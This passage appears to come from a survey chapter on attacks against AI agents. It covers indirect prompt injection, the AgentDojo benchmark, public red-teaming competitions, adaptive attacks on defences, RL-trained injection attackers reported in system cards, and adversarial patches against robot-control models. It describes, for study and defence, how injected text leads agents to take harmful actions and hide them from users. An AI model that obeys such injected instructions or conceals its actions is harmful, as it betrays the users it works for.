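*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read during its work, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program. If the agent follows them, the attacker controls its actions without talking to it. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on applications they had built and on real systems, including Bing Chat.

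An injection is an observation attack, because it changes what the policy observes, not the policy itself. The attacks on Atari agents and simulated robots limited the size of each change to ε, but text has no natural equivalent of this limit, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a thousand words of small talk may change nothing. Threat models for injection therefore usually specify where the attacker may write but give little detail about how much. The proofs that cover every observation within ε of the true one have no obvious counterpart for injection.

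Text also has no firm line between data and instructions. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into fields meant for names or addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens, and often it can't ignore instructions in the data. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requests, the agent has to follow the instructions in that email but not those in an advertisement below it.

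People can write these attacks in ordinary language, as spammers did, without computing a gradient. Simulated robots recover most of their performance after a few clean frames, but injected text, such as a malicious email, stays in a language-model agent's observation for the rest of the task unless the program removes it.

Return is a poor measure of the damage because the attacker usually wants one particular action, such as a payment, and may also want the agent to finish the user's task so that nobody notices. Most studies therefore report the attack success rate.

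Before launching Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four prompt injection techniques could extract users' private information from Gmail.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case combines a user's task, such as summarising unread email, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the design and counts more than 900 such combinations. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, where its tools change the stored messages and balances. The attacker's text goes into marked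 places where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Afterwards a program inspects the environment to see whether, for example, the money moved, so no language model has to judge the result.

AgentDojo also gives each of the attacker's goals to the agent as an ordinary request from the user. This baseline matters because an agent may fail to carry out an attack only because it lacks the ability. Suppose injections succeed in 15% of cases against each of two agents, so the attack success rate alone makes them look equally safe. If the first agent achieves the attacker's goals in 90% of cases when the user asks for them, and the second in 20%, then the first usually refuses injections it could carry out, while the second follows them nearly as often as it is able to.

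In the original experiments, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and a separate attack detector cut this to 8%. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the attacks they used as relatively simple, so these rates are loose lower bounds. They suggested adding stronger attacks and limiting the length or format of injections to better represent real attackers.

### Two public competitions

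People who are paid to break an agent try a wider range of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, that offered prizes for making agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. These figures include direct attacks, such as a user talking a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records.

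A second Gray Swan competition covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved office and household tools, programming, and operating a computer through its screen. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

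Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at that low rate, attackers found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results. They found at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the agent's reply hides it, though a user who loses money may not care whether the agent mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed the check in about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its published rate.

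The attackers had the unusual advantages of seeing the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their attack success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The rates don't bound the worst case, however, because they average over beginners and experts, and over first drafts and finished attacks. A more skilled attacker with the same access could do better. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

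The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the attacks on robust models exploit something general in how language models learn to follow instructions. The results suggest this but don't establish it, because the set included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 and participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next during the competition. One person's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on 9 models and in 21 scenarios.

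Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had first succeeded against. A language model usually samples each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so a single success may be partly luck. In the Claude and GPT families, at least half of the reruns succeeded.

### Reported and adaptive success rates

Developers have proposed defences such as filters that look for injections, special training and warnings placed around untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences, some against injection and others against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its own rules. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

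Researchers attacked the defences using general methods such as gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and manual work by people. Most automated searches of this kind propose a set of attacks, try them on the defended system, and use those that came closest to success to propose the next set. The designers had mostly tested their defences on fixed collections of attacks written before the defences existed. Image researchers had made the same mistake several years earlier. The mistake is arguably easier to make with text, because a filter trained to recognise old injections can block nearly all of them and still miss a new wording.

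### One attempt and many attempts

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attack attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are harder than others and attackers learn from failures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

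These numbers almost exactly fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The chance of at least one success is then 4.7% (0.63 × 0.075) after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The remaining scenarios may still be vulnerable, because an attack that works there once in 10,000 attempts would hardly change any of the three figures.

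The gap can be much wider when the attacker uses the agent to operate programs with graphical interfaces. In a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks without safeguards in place succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after only eight. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a coding test, the same model resisted all the attacks even without safeguards, so a score on one kind of task is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

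An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If an injected email succeeds against an agent one time in a thousand, an attacker who sends it to a thousand of the agent's users can expect one success. Someone is more likely to notice repeated attempts on a single victim.

In June 2026, people made 6,000 attempts to defeat an agent in a public challenge, and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the success rate per attempt would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

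### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can also learn to write injections. It plants text, observes what the frozen victim does, and receives a reward if the victim takes the action the attacker wants. The attackers of KataGo solved the same one-player problem, using Go moves instead of text.

Developers report results from such attackers in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that combines reinforcement learning with search and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It repeated this with a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table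 gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The probes are a safeguard that checks each tool's results before the model acts on them. All the models could reason before acting.

| Model | Original Shade, no probes | Original Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
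| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 appeared more than three times as robust as either Fable model against the original attacker, but it was the least robust of the four models against the stronger attacker when no probes were used. The models, scenarios and number of attempts were the same for both attackers. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

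Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers can't practise on the exact scenario they will attack, and 200 attempts might alert someone. This is a good reason not to treat 56.87% as a forecast. It may still be too low as a worst-case estimate, because Shade did not train against the newest models.

The result for Fable 5.1 also depends on a second model. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable. This happened for about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and attacks succeeded in almost nine out of ten of them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier sent the injections that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8, and those may have been the most dangerous ones. The test measures the whole product well but can't show how robust Fable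 5.1 would be alone.

Shade succeeded much less often when the agent operated a computer through its screen. Against Fable 5.1, 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, with or without probes, compared with 2.50% against Fable 5 without probes. Anthropic also tested browser agents in 110 environments that it keeps out of training, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, across 10 of the environments. With the probes and a second classifier that can block the agent's actions, none succeeded. Professional testers had written these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result shows that the safeguards stop attacks made for a different target. An attacker who had practised against the safeguards might still succeed.

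### Keeping the tests current

Anthropic's card also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 with the same number of attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began including answers from fallback models. The success rate more than doubled, probably in part because of the newer attacks. The July headline referred to browser tests in which no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. In the September browser test, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus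 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded with them.

Models that were attacked in the competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks they collected succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been in the competition, and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not. The same effect may explain part of this improvement.

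Other developers report less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 shows that OpenAI tested the model only against known attacks, and only on connections to outside services. The model's score is therefore hard to compare with any of the figures above.

Developers use prompt injections to train agents as well as to test them. In December 2025, OpenAI described using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent, then training the agent on the attacks it found. OpenAI also conceded that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Willison thinks such training has made attacks much harder. However, an attacker used in training is no longer a good test of the agent, as was the case with each Go attacker KataGo was retrained against, so developers need a different attacker for the results they report. Anthropic's browser environments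 partly meet this need, and retraining Shade against each new model would help further.

### Model size and reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at telling a user's wishes from a stranger's. Zou and colleagues found little correlation between robustness and a model's size, its capability or the amount of computation it uses while answering. Dziemian and colleagues found that models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, were slightly more robust, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and attack success. With 13 models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation smaller than about 0.55 in size, but the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

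The link between capability and resistance was clearer within a single model family. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The link did not hold between families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. The September results are consistent with this in one respect, since Sonnet 5 resisted both versions of Shade far better than the more capable Opus 5 did.

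Reasoning before acting may help a model detect instructions from an untrusted source. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it. Anthropic's card has data for six more comparisons, all without probes.

| Test | Opus 5, reasoning on / off | Sonnet 5, reasoning on / off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, original Shade | 2.68% / 3.61% | 0.30% / 0.15% |
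| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% / 84.94% | 19.47% / 40.30% |
| Computer use | 0.18% / 3.57% | 2.25% / 4.86% |

Attacks succeeded less often with reasoning on in four of the six comparisons, including both computer-use tests. The exceptions show that reasoning isn't a dependable defence. Fallback models also answered many of Opus 5's coding requests, which complicates those two comparisons. The experiments compared only reasoning on with reasoning off, so they can't show whether longer reasoning would help further.

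Earlier comparisons of this kind need care because Gray Swan discovered that some of its "without thinking" runs for the Claude 5 models had used reasoning, which the software switched on by default. The September card corrects the error. Reasoning may also give attackers something to imitate. In the competition, the most successful type of attack contained text that looked like the model's own reasoning. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, although most of the models had their reasoning switched off.

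### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into movements. An image encoder converts each image into a list of numbers called a representation. The model combines this with a representation of the instruction, and its last part converts the result into a short series of arm and gripper movements. The robot carries these out, takes new images and repeats the process.

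Developers usually build a robot-control model by starting with one trained on images and text from the internet, then training it to imitate recorded demonstrations by people operating robots. An attacker can therefore interfere with the picture, the instruction or the connection between them. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) introduced VLA-Fool, a set of tests that covers all three. Some of its attacks change the wording of the instruction, and some add noise or a printed patch to the picture. Others make the picture and the instruction appear not to match, so that the robot no longer connects the word "cup" with the cup in front of it. The tests include white-box and black-box versions.

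An attacker must intercept the instruction between the user and the robot to change it, but can use a patch or an object just by placing it in the camera's view.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed patches that target the image encoder. Let E(x) be the representation of picture x, and x′ the same picture with the patch in it. Their attack looks for a patch that

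makes E(x′) as different as possible from E(x), and weakens its match with the representation of the instruction

The same method works on models with different designs and on different robots because the attacker does not have to calculate what the arm will do. The attacker still needs a way to compute the representations, such as a public copy of the encoder. As with the attacks on Atari agents, a large change inside the network may not make the robot fail.

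As a defence, Xu and colleagues reverse the first aim and train the encoder further so that E(x′) stays close to E(x), much as the smoothness penalty for simulated robots kept the policy's actions steady. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, which saves computation. A fair test of this defence requires new patches made against the retrained encoder.

A flat patch may stop working when the camera sees it from the side. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a sphere, which has the same outline from every direction. They optimised the pattern on its surface to simultaneously disrupt the arm's planned path, its individual movements and the completion of the task. They tested it in simulation and on real robots, with two widely used models, Pi0 and RDT. Placing the sphere in view reduced the models' average success rates by 31.2% to 39.9%. In complex scenes,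 success rates fell to nearly zero.

This attack is easy to carry out once someone has made the sphere, and it doesn't depend on a particular task. But any unfamiliar object can distract a robot or hide part of the scene, so the effect of the pattern can only be measured by comparing the sphere with a plain one of the same size in the same place.

Robot policies trained on demonstrations alone, without pretraining on internet images and text, are also easy to attack. The optimised attacks on surgical robots reduced such policies' success rates by more than the sphere reduced those of Pi0 and RDT. This doesn't show that the larger models are safer, because the tasks were different and the surgical attacks altered the policy's input directly, while the sphere affected the input only through a real camera.

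To find out whether the additional training helps, researchers would have to train both kinds of policy on the same demonstrations and give each attacker the same access and number of trials. They would also need to design a separate attack for each policy, because a patch designed for one model's encoder may fail on a policy with a different encoder.
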